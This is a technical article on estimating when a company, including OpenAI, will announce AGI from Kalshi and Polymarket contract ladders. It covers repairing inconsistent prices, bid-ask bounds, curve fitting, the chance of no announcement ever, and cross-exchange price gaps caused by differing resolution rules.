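A larger contradiction can also change the estimates for earlier dates. If the April 2028 contract had last traded at 30 cents, its average with January 2028 would have been 40. That is lower than the 40.5 for July and October 2027, so the method would have averaged all four prices and assigned 40.25 to each date.

Angelini's correction for inflation ladders, which sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, gives a different result. The positive probabilities on the April ladder, including the 39% beyond the last deadline, sum to 106%, so each is divided by 1.06.

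| Announcement before | Last trade | Isotonic regression | Set to zero and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 17% | 17% | 16.0% |
| 1 October 2026 | 19% | 19% | 17.9% |
| 1 January 2027 | 28% | 28% | 26.4% |
| 1 April 2027 | 31% | 31% | 29.2% |
| 1 July 2027 | 41% | 40.5% | 38.7% |
| 1 October 2027 | 40% | 40.5% | 38.7% |
| 1 January 2028 | 50% | 48% | 48.1% |
| 1 April 2028 | 46% | 48% | 48.1% |
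| 1 July 2028 | 52% | 52% | 53.8% |
| 1 October 2028 | 56% | 56% | 57.5% |
| 1 January 2029 | 59% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| 1 January 2030 | 58% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| 1 January 2031 | 61% | 61% | 63.2% |
| Later, or never | 39% | 39% | 36.8% |

After isotonic regression, the cumulative probability is 48% on 1 April 2028 and 52% on 1 July. Spreading the four percentage points evenly over the quarter puts the median in mid-May. Rescaling puts the median at about 1 May.

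The difference in the tail matters more because it has a consistent direction. Between July 2027 and January 2028, the last trade rose by nine cents, from 41 to 50. Subtraction gives −1 for the first quarter and +10 for the second, so setting the −1 to zero turns a nine-point rise into a ten-point one. Correcting each breach this way adds probability before the last deadline, and rescaling then takes some of it from the tail. More breaches therefore mean a smaller tail, even if the errors in the prices are as often too high as too low. A ladder with many closely spaced dates is especially vulnerable, since small errors are more likely to put neighbouring prices in the wrong order. Isotonic regression changes the tail only when it has to average the last contract with the one before it.

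When isotonic regression gives two dates the same cumulative probability, it leaves no probability between them. The repaired ladder gives 0% to the third quarter of 2027, 7.5% to the fourth, 0% to the first quarter of 2028 and 4% to the second. Traders probably don't believe that companies will announce AGI only in alternate quarters, so the repaired figures are more useful for estimating the probability by a given date or within a whole year than within a single quarter.

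### Giving more weight to better prices

Equal weighting assumes that prices from active and neglected contracts are equally informative. Giving the January 2028 contract three times the weight of the April 2028 contract would raise their average from 48 cents to 49 and move the median from mid-May to about 1 May. The reverse weighting would lower the average to 47 cents and move the median to late May.

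This choice can move the median by as much as five months, because the curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%. Ignoring the April price would set both dates at 50% and put the median at 1 January 2028. Ignoring the January price would set both at 46% and put the median at about 1 June.

Total volume is a poor weight because it includes trades from long before the snapshot. Octagon counts 5,024 contracts traded over the life of the July 2026 rung, and on many days there were no trades. The price of Yes was between 5 and 17 cents, so buyers of Yes paid at most about $850 in total. Volume since the last important news would be a better weight, as would the money behind the current bids and asks.

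The weights could also come from the spread. Statisticians usually combine measurements of different quality by weighting each one by the inverse of its variance. If the typical error in a price is proportional to its spread, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the spread. The spread was seven cents on the January 2028 contract and six on the April 2028 contract, so this rule gives an average of 47.7 cents, almost the same as equal weights give.

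The rule fails for January 2029 and January 2030. The spreads were four cents and one cent, so the January 2030 price gets sixteen times as much weight and the average is 58.1 cents, close to that contract's last trade of 58. But by then buyers were bidding 61 cents for it. The narrow spread was good evidence that the price was between 61 and 62 cents, but no evidence for the older trade at 58. Midpoints should therefore be weighted by the spread, and last trades by their age.

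### Where the contradictions came from

A trade happens when someone accepts a standing offer, so its price is the bid or the ask at that moment. If the last trade is outside the current bid and ask, the offers have changed since. This was true of four contracts in the April snapshot:

- July 2026 last traded at 17 cents, and the ask was 16.
- July 2027 last traded at 41 cents, and the ask was 40.
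- January 2028 last traded at 50 cents, and the ask was 49.
- January 2030 last traded at 58 cents, and the bid was 61.

Each of the three breaches involves one of these contracts. Moving each of the four stale prices to the nearest current offer makes them 16, 40, 49 and 61 cents. This removes two of the three breaches, because July and October 2027 are then both at 40 cents and January 2030 is two cents above January 2029.

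The remaining breach, with January 2028 at 49 cents and April 2028 at 46, comes from the spread. The January price is now at the top of its range of 42 to 49 cents, probably because someone bought that contract. The April price is at the bottom of its range of 46 to 52, probably because someone else sold that one. The two trades look contradictory even if both traders thought the later date was more likely.

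The midpoints rise or stay level through all thirteen dates, so they need no repair. They give a median of about 7 May 2028 and a tail of 38.5%. Diercks and colleagues found midpoints less reliable than last trades for interest rates, but some of the contracts they studied had very large spreads, whereas the widest on the April AGI ladder was seven cents.

This explanation assumes that Octagon collected the trades and the offers at the same time. If it recorded the offers some minutes later, a last trade could fall outside them even if it was recent. The spread would still explain much of the disagreement, since the offers were compatible with a steadily rising curve.

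### How much the prices moved without news

The contradictions also appeared and disappeared within days. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) lists five prices from the same Kalshi ladder on 28 March 2026, without specifying whether they were trades, bids or asks.

| Announcement before | 28 March | About 8 April, last trade |
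|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | 51% | 46% |
| 1 July 2028 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 January 2029 | 56% | 59% |
| 1 January 2030 | 57% | 58% |
| 1 January 2031 | 62% | 61% |

On 28 March, the April 2028 contract was three cents above the July 2028 contract. By about 8 April, it was six cents below. Subtracting the April price from the July price gives a probability of −3% for an announcement in the second quarter of 2028 on the first date and 6% on the second, although the price for 2031 moved by only one cent.

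Isotonic regression on the five March prices replaces 51 and 48 cents with their average, 49.5, which puts the median in mid-July 2028, two months later than in April. The median may be later still, because PredictMarketCap lists the prices from highest to lowest and leaves out October 2028. If these were the five highest prices on the ladder, the October contract cost no more than 48 cents. Isotonic regression would then average all three prices to 49 cents or less, moving the median to mid-October at the earliest.

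The July 2026 contract was even more erratic. Octagon records a rise from 5 to 14 cents on 28 March, a fall from 16 to 7 on 1 April, a fall from 14 to 6 on 5 April and a rise from 6 to 14 the next day. It found no news to explain any of these changes, but a wide spread could produce them without any change of opinion. If the bid was 6 cents and the ask was 14, the last trade price would move between the two as sellers and buyers took turns, and the chance of an announcement would appear to more than double overnight.

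Such swings change the implied probability of the intervals on either side of the contract's date. With October 2026 at 19 cents, a July price of 6 cents would imply a 13% probability of an announcement in the third quarter of 2026, while a July price of 14 cents would imply 5%. Neither figure is strong evidence of what traders expected to happen that summer.

### A range for each date instead of a single price

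An analyst can avoid choosing a single price for each date by treating the bid and the ask as lower and upper limits on the probability of an announcement by then. That probability cannot fall as the date gets later, which can narrow the limits. Each date's lower limit becomes the highest bid on that date or any earlier one, and its upper limit becomes the lowest ask on that date or any later one.

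In the April snapshot, this changes two of the thirteen ranges. The ask was 63 cents for January 2029 but 62 for January 2030, so the upper limit for January 2029 falls to 62%. The bid was 59 cents for January 2031 but 61 for January 2030, so the lower limit for January 2031 rises to 61%.

By 21 April 2026, Kalshi's January 2030 contract had a bid of 54 cents and an ask of 62 cents. A 56-cent bid on an earlier deadline narrows the probability range from 54–62% to 56–62%. The January 2030 contract's spread had been one cent in the earlier snapshot, less than two weeks before.

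In the early April snapshot, these limits place the median in the first nine months of 2028. It must be later than 1 January 2028, because the upper limit for that date was 49%, and no later than 1 October, when the lower limit was 50%. The three methods give medians of mid-May, 7 May and 1 May, all inside this range, and the choice between them matters much less than the uncertainty in the prices.

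The probability that the announcement comes between two deadlines is at least the later date's lower limit minus the earlier date's upper limit, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the later date's upper limit minus the earlier date's lower limit. The next table gives these bounds for calendar years, alongside the figures from isotonic regression.

| First announcement | Isotonic regression on last trades | Range from bids and asks |
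|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 28% | 23–28% |
| During 2027 | 20% | 14–26% |
| During 2028 | 10.5% | 10–20% |
| During 2029 | 0% | 0–3% |
| During 2030 | 2.5% | 0–3% |
| Later, or never | 39% | 36–39% |

The ranges for single quarters are too wide to be useful. The probability for the first quarter of 2028, for example, could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and for the second quarter anywhere from 0% to 8%. The offers are equally compatible with a smooth curve and with the peaks and gaps that a bar chart of the thirteen dates shows in those quarters.

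The hazard rate drops after 2028 by far more than the spreads can explain. It was at least 20% for 2028, even with the limits chosen to make it as low as possible, but at most about 7% for 2029 and about 8% for 2030. These prices imply at most a 12% chance that a company will announce AGI in 2029 or 2030 if none has done so before then.

Traders could reasonably think there was, say, a 38% chance that no company would ever use the required words, perhaps because AI companies had stopped treating AGI as a single point. The cumulative probability of an announcement could then never exceed 62%, however quickly the technology improved. Each year without an announcement would also make it more likely that the industry had abandoned the term.

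The prices may understate the chance of an announcement in 2029 or 2030. A buyer of the January 2031 contract may have to wait almost five years to be paid, so they may refuse to pay 64 cents even if the contract has a 75% chance of paying out. The flat end of the ladder could reflect this wait as well as traders' beliefs.

### A peak from contracts that move at different times

Prices can also be misleading when they are in the right order. On 8 April, the April 2027 contract rose from 22 to 31 cents. Suppose its neighbours were already at their snapshot prices, 28 cents for January 2027 and 41 cents for July 2027. Before the rise, subtraction would have given −6% to the first quarter of 2027 and 19% to the second. Isotonic regression would have removed the negative figure but still given the second quarter 16%. After the rise, subtraction gave 3% and 10%, so the earlier peak in the second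 quarter would have come from one low price.

A larger peak appeared later in the month, this time without any breach. On 21 April, Kalshi's quotes for the relatively active January 2027 contract had fallen to 13 cents bid and 14 cents ask. The July 2027 contract was at 38 and 40 cents. Using the midpoints, the hazard rate for the first half of 2027 was

(0.39 − 0.135) / (1 − 0.135) = 29.5%.

In the early April snapshot, the corresponding figure was 19%, and the hazard rates for the next two half-years were 10% and 11%.

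The spreads cannot account for the new peak, because the hazard rate stays between 28% and 31% whichever of their limits are used. Neither figure comes from an old trade, since both contracts had standing offers.

Standing offers can still be out of date if the traders who made them have not reconsidered them. The two snapshots give some reason to suspect this. The midpoint for January 2027 fell by 12 cents, from 25.5 to 13.5, while the midpoint for July 2027 fell by only half a cent, from 39.5 to 39. For both changes to be accurate, nearly all the probability that traders removed from the period before January 2027 must have moved into the next six months.

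Two simple assumptions give a very different price for July 2027. The first is that traders became less confident about an announcement before January 2027 but did not change their view of the six months after that. The hazard rate for the first half of 2027 would stay at 19%, and the July contract should have fallen to about 30 cents:

1 − 0.865 × (0.605 / 0.745) = 0.298.

Here 0.865 is the new probability of no announcement before January 2027. The fraction, computed from the earlier snapshot, is the chance of getting from January to July without one.

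The second assumption is that traders came to expect slower progress towards an announcement in every period. An analyst can represent this by raising each probability of no announcement to the same power. The January 2027 probability rose from 0.745 to 0.865, which requires a power of about 0.49. The same power increases the July 2027 probability from 0.605 to about 0.78, so the July contract should have fallen to about 22 cents.

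| Assumption about the change since early April | Price of July 2027 | Hazard rate, first half of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Both contracts are up to date | 39¢ | 29.5% |
| Only the period before January 2027 became less likely | 30¢ | 19% |
| Every period became less likely in proportion | 22¢ | 10% |

The prices do not rule out the first row. News that a company had postponed an announcement from late 2026 to early 2027 would lower the price of the January contract and leave the July contract almost unchanged. Without such news, traders more likely updated the active contract and paid less attention to the other. Anyone who agreed could have sold the July Yes at 38 cents, eight cents above the value in the second row, but the profit might have been small if the bid was for only a few shares.

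The next trades would help separate the two explanations. If the July price was out of date, it should fall towards the January price once trading resumes, even without further news. If traders expected an announcement in early 2027, the gap should persist. Old prices also hid part of the reaction to news in Angelini's inflation data, so such a delay would not be unusual.

Until the July contract has an up-to-date price, an analyst can leave it out and calculate a single probability for the period from January 2027 to the next deadline with recent trading. This loses some detail about 2027, but a six-month hazard rate of 29.5% is not useful if one of the two prices behind it is two weeks older than the other.

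## Three dates for AGI at OpenAI, and the many curves that fit them

Kalshi has a shorter ladder on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. In early 2026 it had three open contracts, for an announcement before 2027, 2028 and 2030. Two older contracts, for 2024 and 2025, had already resolved to No. The three prices rise with the deadline, so they need no correction, but they leave most of the distribution undetermined. The ladder has no contract for an announcement before 2029 and none with a deadline after the start of 2030. An analyst who wants a complete curve has to fill these gaps, and several standard methods give similar answers up to 2030 but very different ones afterwards.

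The last contract pays if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has achieved AGI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a cryptocurrency wallet can trade these contracts. OpenAI is also the source for checking the outcome.

### What the three prices settle

Octagon AI lists Yes prices of 16, 28 and 48 cents and No prices of 85, 73 and 57 cents. As on the thirteen-date ladder, these are probably asks, which would put the Yes bids at 15, 27 and 43 cents. The snapshot is undated, but the page mentions an OpenAI post from 25 February 2026 and describes a conference starting on 16 March as upcoming.

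| First announcement | From the Yes asks | Range from bids and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16% | 15–16% |
| During 2027 | 12% | 11–13% |
| During 2028 or 2029 | 20% | 15–21% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 52% | 52–57% |

These figures need no assumption about the shape of the curve. More than half of the probability is tail mass.

The median cannot fall before 2030, because even the ask for the last contract is below 50 cents. It could be in January 2030 or in 2060, or there could be no median date, if traders think the chance of an announcement ever coming is below 50%. Earlier quantiles have limits on both sides. The probability must reach 25% in 2027 and 40% in 2028 or 2029.

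The mean has a lower limit only. To find it, move all the probability in each period to the start of that period. Measured from 1 March 2026, the start date for all the calculations below, the three deadlines are 0.838, 1.837 and 3.838 years away, so the average wait is at least

0.12 × 0.838 + 0.20 × 1.837 + 0.52 × 3.838 = 2.46 years.

Nothing in the prices sets an upper limit, since part of the 52% could lie arbitrarily far in the future.

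### Filling the gaps between deadlines

The probability of an announcement before 2029 must be between 28% and 48%, the prices for the dates on either side. To narrow it down, an analyst has to decide how the probability builds up over 2028 and 2029.

Linear interpolation spreads it evenly. If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative probabilities at two neighbouring deadlines, and u is the fraction of the time between them that has passed, then

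F(t) = F₁ + u(F₂ − F₁).

At the start of 2029, u is almost exactly one half, which gives 38.0%.

An even spread implies a rising hazard rate, because the same amount of probability arrives each month while the probability that remains keeps shrinking. The alternative is to hold the hazard rate constant between deadlines:

1 − F(t) = (1 − F₁) × [(1 − F₂) / (1 − F₁)]^u.

This gives 38.8% at the start of 2029. The continuous annual hazard rate is the natural logarithm of (1 − F₁) / (1 − F₂), divided by the years between the deadlines. It is 0.208 for the ten months to the end of 2026, 0.154 for 2027, and 0.163 for 2028 and 2029.

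Both methods put a corner in the curve at every deadline, as if traders' expectations changed abruptly each New Year's Day. A cubic spline joins the points with smooth pieces instead. An ordinary cubic spline can overshoot and then dip, which would give some months a negative probability. A monotone cubic spline avoids this by limiting the slope at each deadline. With h for the length of the interval in years and m₁ and m₂ for the slopes at its two ends, each piece is

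F(t) = (1 + 2u)(1 − u)²F₁ + u²(3 − 2u)F₂ + hu(1 − u)²m₁ − hu²(1 − u)m₂.

A common rule sets the slope at each inner deadline to a weighted harmonic mean of the average slopes on either side, which keeps the slope close to the smaller of the two. This gives 38.6% for the start of 2029.

| Method | Probability before 2029 | Date the probability reaches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 28–48% | 2028 or 2029 |
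| Linear | 38.0% | 14 March 2029 |
| Constant hazard | 38.8% | 13 February 2029 |
| Monotone cubic spline | 38.6% | 20 February 2029 |

The methods differ by less than one percentage point, which is small compared with the five-cent spread on the 2030 contract. But all three assume that nothing special happens in 2028 or 2029. If traders expected an announcement to coincide with a particular product launch, most of the 20% could fall within a few weeks, and a smooth interpolation would not show that.

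The same methods give different results after the last deadline. If the straight line continues at its last slope of ten percentage points a year, it reaches 100% in March 2035, which rules out a later announcement. If the last hazard rate continues, the curve never reaches 100%, and there is a 10% chance of no announcement by the end of 2039. The mean wait under this second assumption is 6.0 years.

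### Maximum entropy

Maximum entropy is an attempt to avoid such arbitrary choices. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a probability density f it is

−∫ f(t) ln f(t) dt,

and the method picks the density with the highest entropy among all those that match the prices. The idea is to add as little information as possible beyond what the market supplies.

When time is measured in ordinary years, the density with the highest entropy is flat between two deadlines, so the method reproduces linear interpolation. The method still depends on a decision about what counts as evenly spread. If time were measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from one year to two counts as much as going from two to four, the density would be flat on that scale, and the probability before 2029 would be 39.8% instead of 38.0%.

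In the open tail, it gives no answer at all. Spreading the 52% over 50 years gives a higher entropy than spreading it over 20, and spreading it over 500 gives a higher one still, so there is no maximum. The usual solution is to fix the mean of the tail in advance. If the average wait after the start of 2030 is to be M years, the density with the highest entropy is exponential:

f(t) = (0.52 / M) × e^(−s/M), where s is the time since the start of 2030.

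Raising M from 5 to 20 years raises the chance of no announcement by the end of 2039 from 7% to 32% and moves the median from March 2030 to October 2030. Both curves match all three prices exactly. The overall mean rises from 5.4 to 13.2 years, and the analyst's choice of M determines it almost directly.

### Exponential, Weibull and lognormal curves

Another approach is to choose one formula for the whole curve and adjust its parameters until the curve passes close to the prices. The formula then also determines the tail.

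The simplest is the exponential, which has the same hazard rate λ at all times:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

Its median is ln 2 / λ and its mean is 1 / λ. The Weibull curve adds a second parameter, k, which lets the hazard rate change steadily:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/θ)^k).

The hazard rate falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, while θ stretches or compresses the curve. The lognormal curve assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve:

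F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). A lognormal suits someone who thinks an estimate of the wait could as easily be too long by a factor of two as too short by a factor of two. The gamma curve, which expert surveys have used, has a density proportional to t^(a−1) × e^(−βt) and a mean of a / β.

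For each curve, the table gives the fit that minimizes the sum of squared differences from the three probabilities, 16%, 28% and 48%.

| Curve | Parameters | Fitted values at the three deadlines | Median | Date of 90% | No announcement by end of 2039 | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | λ = 0.176 | 13.7%, 27.6%, 49.1% | February 2030 | 2039 | 9% | 5.7 years |
| Gamma | a = 0.85, β = 0.133 | 15.5%, 28.6%, 47.8% | April 2030 | 2041 | 12% | 6.4 years |
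| Weibull | k = 0.89, θ = 6.24 | 15.5%, 28.6%, 47.8% | April 2030 | 2042 | 13% | 6.6 years |
| Lognormal | μ = 1.45, σ = 1.56 | 14.9%, 29.5%, 47.3% | June 2030 | 2057 | 23% | 14.5 years |

The four medians are within four months of each other, about four years after the start date. The lognormal has a mean more than twice that of any other curve and reaches 90% about 15 years later than the Weibull. Yet these two curves differ by at most one percentage point at each of the three deadlines.

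The lognormal's mean is so long because its hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Arrivals after 2039 have 23% of the probability but account for 79% of the mean, compared with 30% of the mean under the exponential. The lognormal's mean therefore depends mostly on the 2040s and later, a period no trader has been able to bet on.

The gamma and Weibull curves fit best, which is some reason to prefer them. But the last contract's price could be anywhere from 43 to 48 cents, so a better test is whether a curve passes between the bid and the ask at every deadline. The exponential curve fails this test because the 15-cent bid on the first contract requires a hazard rate of at least 0.194, while the 28-cent ask on the second allows at most 0.179. Measuring time from any other day between late February and mid-March would not remove this conflict, although a stale quote or an inflated price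 on the cheapest contract could have caused it.

The gamma, Weibull and lognormal curves all pass the test, with slightly different parameters. The gamma again gives nearly the same results as the Weibull, so the next table leaves it out:

| Curve within the bids and asks | Values at the three deadlines | Median | No announcement by end of 2039 | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 0.85, θ = 6.80 | 15.5%, 28.0%, 45.9% | End of July 2030 | 16% | 7.4 years |
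| Lognormal, μ = 1.62, σ = 1.73 | 15.0%, 28.0%, 43.8% | March 2031 | 28% | 22.5 years |

The means of the two curves are 15 years apart, but a trader could not profit at the quoted prices by betting on either curve against the other.

### The same problem in expert surveys

Researchers who study AI timelines have long fitted curves to sparse forecasts. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asked each AI researcher for three year-probability pairs per milestone. It fitted a gamma curve to each set of three pairs and then averaged the curves.

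A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but not, in general, three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that when the curve could not match all three, it often matched two closely and was barely influenced by the other, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

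Adamczewski traces these misses to the use of squared differences in probability, which treat a gap of five percentage points the same way at 50% as at 99%. He recommends the log loss instead,

−Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))],

where pᵢ is the stated probability for date tᵢ. It penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. On the OpenAI ladder the choice hardly matters, because all three prices are well away from both ends. Refitting the exponential with the log loss raises λ from 0.176 to 0.179 and brings the median forward by about three weeks.

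He also replaced the gamma with flexible interpolated curves that pass through all three points. Neither these nor Weibull or generalised gamma curves changed the survey's combined forecast much. The choice of curve mattered less here than in the tables above because the combined forecast averages over many respondents, and most of the individual gamma fits were already acceptable. Half of the respondents were also asked for the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, so the curve only had to join up answers that covered most of the distribution, whereas the OpenAI ladder stops at 48%.

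The survey's other respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods, which is closer to what Kalshi's contracts provide. For the automation of all occupations, their median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. For at least half of these respondents, the date of a 50% chance was therefore more than 50 years away, beyond the periods they were asked about, and had to be extrapolated from the gamma curve. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that full automation may never happen.

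### The probability that it never happens

OpenAI might never announce AGI. The technology might not arrive, or OpenAI could stop using the term, merge with another company, or close. All the curves so far rule this out because they approach 100% given enough time.

Medical statisticians face a similar question when some patients are cured and will never relapse, and their solution works here too. Let c be the probability that the announcement never comes, and let G(t) be the distribution of its date if it does come. Then

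F(t) = (1 − c) × G(t).

The market gives prices for F at three dates. For any c between 0 and 52%, dividing the prices by 1 − c gives a valid G, so every row of the next table matches all three prices exactly. The medians in the last column are linearly interpolated.

| Probability of never (c) | Before 2027, if ever | Before 2028, if ever | Before 2030, if ever | Median date, if ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
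| 0% | 16% | 28% | 48% | 2030 or later |
| 20% | 20% | 35% | 60% | March 2029 |
| 40% | 27% | 47% | 80% | March 2028 |
| 52% | 33% | 58% | 100% | September 2027 |

In the bottom row, traders are certain that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 or not at all. In the top row, they are certain that it will do so eventually and expect to wait until at least 2030. Both views produce the same prices. The mean wait is infinite if c is above zero, and the distribution has no finite median if c is above 50%.

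Choosing a formula for G and fitting its parameters together with c gives a single value for c, but that value depends on the formula. With an exponential G, least squares gives a 25% probability that the announcement never comes, and a hazard rate of 0.266 if it does come. With a Weibull or lognormal G, least squares puts the probability of no announcement at zero.

The prices imply a higher hazard rate in 2026 than in later years. An exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, so it can fit a falling rate only if it assigns some probability to the announcement never happening. A Weibull with k below 1 already has a falling rate, as does a lognormal after its early peak, and adding a chance of never to either makes the fit worse. The exponential with this added chance fits the three prices more closely than the plain exponential does, and it gives a 27% chance of no announcement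 by the end of 2039, three times the plain version's figure. An analyst who looked only at that improvement might conclude that traders see a one-in-four chance of never.

Contracts with later deadlines would narrow the range but not remove it, because a contract pays the same whether the event comes after its deadline or never. If Kalshi listed a contract for an announcement before 2040 and it traded at 65 cents, c could be no higher than 35%. It could still be zero, with the whole 35% spread over later decades.

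### Which figures to report

For survey forecasts, Adamczewski prefers to give the dates when the probability reaches 20% and 80%, rather than only the year it reaches 50%, so that readers can see the uncertainty. The OpenAI ladder allows a version of this with lower percentages. Across the interpolation methods and the fitted curves, the probability of an announcement reaches 20% between April and June 2027 and 40% between January and March 2029. An 80% date would depend on the curve as much as the 90% dates above do.

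The median is a borderline case because it lies just past the last deadline, and a small change in price moves it a long way. If the hazard rate for 2028 and 2029 continues into the 2030s, the median is at the end of March 2030 using the asks and in January 2031 using the bids. Other snapshots add to the uncertainty. Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026) gives 42% for an announcement before 2030 as of 9 February, and Solflare listed the three contracts at 15, 26 and 44 cents in a copy stored on 3 April. By the same method, the Solflare prices imply a median in late October 2030, seven months later than the asks in Octagon AI's snapshot do, although 44 cents is within that snapshot's bid-ask spread.

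None of these prices reached 50 cents, so "2030 or later, if ever" describes the median accurately in all three snapshots. A more precise date should come with the name of the curve that produced it, and so should the mean, any quantile above about 48%, and the chance of an announcement in a particular year after 2029. The prices give only an upper limit on the probability that an announcement never comes, which is 52% from the asks or 57% from the bids.

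## The same AGI announcement priced on two exchanges

Polymarket also lists a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, so the first rung of Kalshi's OpenAI ladder has a second price. In mid-June 2026, a third-party tracker showed an OpenAI announcement at 5% on Kalshi and 13% on Polymarket. It also showed Kalshi's contract on an announcement by any company before 2027 at 12%.

These prices conflict in two ways. Contracts that pay on the same event should cost the same, but the two OpenAI prices were eight cents apart. An announcement by OpenAI also can't be more probable than an announcement by at least one company, since OpenAI is a company. Yet Polymarket's price for OpenAI was a cent higher than Kalshi's price for any company.

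### Checking the quotes

The tracker's Kalshi page is inconsistent about how far prices had moved that week, so its 5% figure needs checking against other quotes for the same announcement.

| Date | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| About early March 2026 | 15–16¢ | – |
| 3 April 2026 | 15¢ | – |
| Mid-May 2026 | – | 14¢ |
| 3 June 2026 | – | 12¢ |
| Mid-June 2026 | 5¢ | 13¢ |

The March figures are probably a bid and an ask, and the others are unlabelled. The May price comes from Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and the 3 June price comes from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). Both prices are close to the tracker's 13% for Polymarket.

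The Kalshi figure is harder to confirm, because the previous quote is more than two months older. Kalshi's contract on any company fell over the same period, from a midpoint of 25.5 cents in early April to 12 cents in June. If the OpenAI contract had fallen in the same proportion, it would have cost about 7 cents. A price of 5 cents is therefore believable, but the true gap between the exchanges may have been closer to 6 cents than 8.

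The exchanges' prices had been closer before, at most four points apart. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, apparently from late 2025, reports that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year.

### What a trader could earn from the gap

At the June prices, a trader could buy Yes on Kalshi for 5 cents and No on Polymarket for 87, a total of 92 cents. If the two contracts settle the same way, one of these shares pays a dollar and the trader gains 8 cents.

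Costs reduce that gain. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) assumes a one-cent spread on each exchange, which adds half a cent to each share. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee as 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, rounded up, or about 0.4 cents at a price of 5.5 cents. The trader's money is also tied up until the end of December, so the trader loses about 2 cents of earnings if it could have earned 4% a year elsewhere.

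| | Per pair of shares |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two prices | 8.0¢ |
| Spreads | −1.0¢ |
| Kalshi's fee | −0.4¢ |
| Six and a half months without the money | −2.0¢ |
| Remaining profit | 4.6¢ |

This calculation follows Gebele and Matthes in assuming no fee on Polymarket. A fee there at Kalshi's rate would take another 0.8 cents.

Wider spreads would reduce the profit more, to about 1.4 cents per pair if both spreads were four cents. Even at 4.6 cents per pair, a thousand pairs would earn $46 on about $934, and a trader might struggle to buy that many without moving the price. Orrery recorded only $10 of trading in the Polymarket contract over 24 hours in mid-May.

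The largest risk is that the two contracts settle differently. If Polymarket settles Yes and Kalshi settles No, both of the trader's shares are worthless. In the opposite case, both pay. Let q be the probability that only Polymarket settles Yes, and r the probability that only Kalshi does. The pair then returns 1 − q + r dollars on average, so the expected profit disappears once q − r reaches 4.6%.

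The same two probabilities determine how far apart the prices should be:

P(Polymarket pays Yes) − P(Kalshi pays Yes) = q − r.

An eight-cent gap is therefore consistent if traders think there is at least an 8% chance of a statement that satisfies Polymarket's rules but not Kalshi's. Such statements would account for most of Polymarket's 13%, so traders would have to think an ambiguous statement is more likely than a clear one.

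### How the rules differ

ClearMarket reproduces Polymarket's rules in full. Solflare gives a two-sentence version of Kalshi's, worded for the last rung of the ladder.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Required statement | OpenAI "has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" | OpenAI has "attained AGI" |
| Who may make it | "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" | OpenAI |
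| Evidence | Official information from OpenAI, and also "a consensus of credible reporting" | "Outcome verified from OpenAI" |
| Deadline | End of 2026, US Eastern Time | End of the year before the one in the rung's name |
| Who settles a dispute | Holders of the UMA token | Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee |

Polymarket's wording is broader. It explicitly includes announcements by an OpenAI representative, so a remark by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in an interview could count. It also allows news reports as evidence, but has no rule for reports that contradict OpenAI. ClearMarket gives the rules a C for clarity because of that gap. Orrery rates the risk of a disputed result as low, but only because it found no warning signs in the contract's metadata.

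The exchanges also decide results differently. Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain system in which an approved participant proposes a result and others have two hours to challenge it. If someone does, holders of the UMA token can vote on the outcome, and the largest holders have the most votes. Kalshi decides results itself under its own rules.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI did not literally say that it had created or attained AGI. But if most news outlets had reported the statement as such a claim, a Yes holder could have used that coverage to argue for a Yes resolution on Polymarket, but not on Kalshi, which relies on OpenAI alone.

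In November, a clip of Altman at a conference spread online as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that the clip took him out of context, and that he had said there was no clear line between not having AGI and having it. Polymarket requires credible reporting, which should exclude a misleading clip, but its traders still have to consider how token holders would vote if reputable outlets repeated the mistake.

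If both contracts settle as No, that will not show that their rules were equivalent. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) points out that contracts can reach the same result even if they promised different payments in circumstances that never arose. Traders in June had to price those circumstances too.

### Why gaps between exchanges persist

Gebele and Matthes looked for matching contracts among more than 100,000 events listed on ten exchanges between 2018 and August 2025. They used language models to compare the descriptions and rules, and people checked samof the matches. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another exchange. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices were typically 2–4% away from where they should have been after trading costs.

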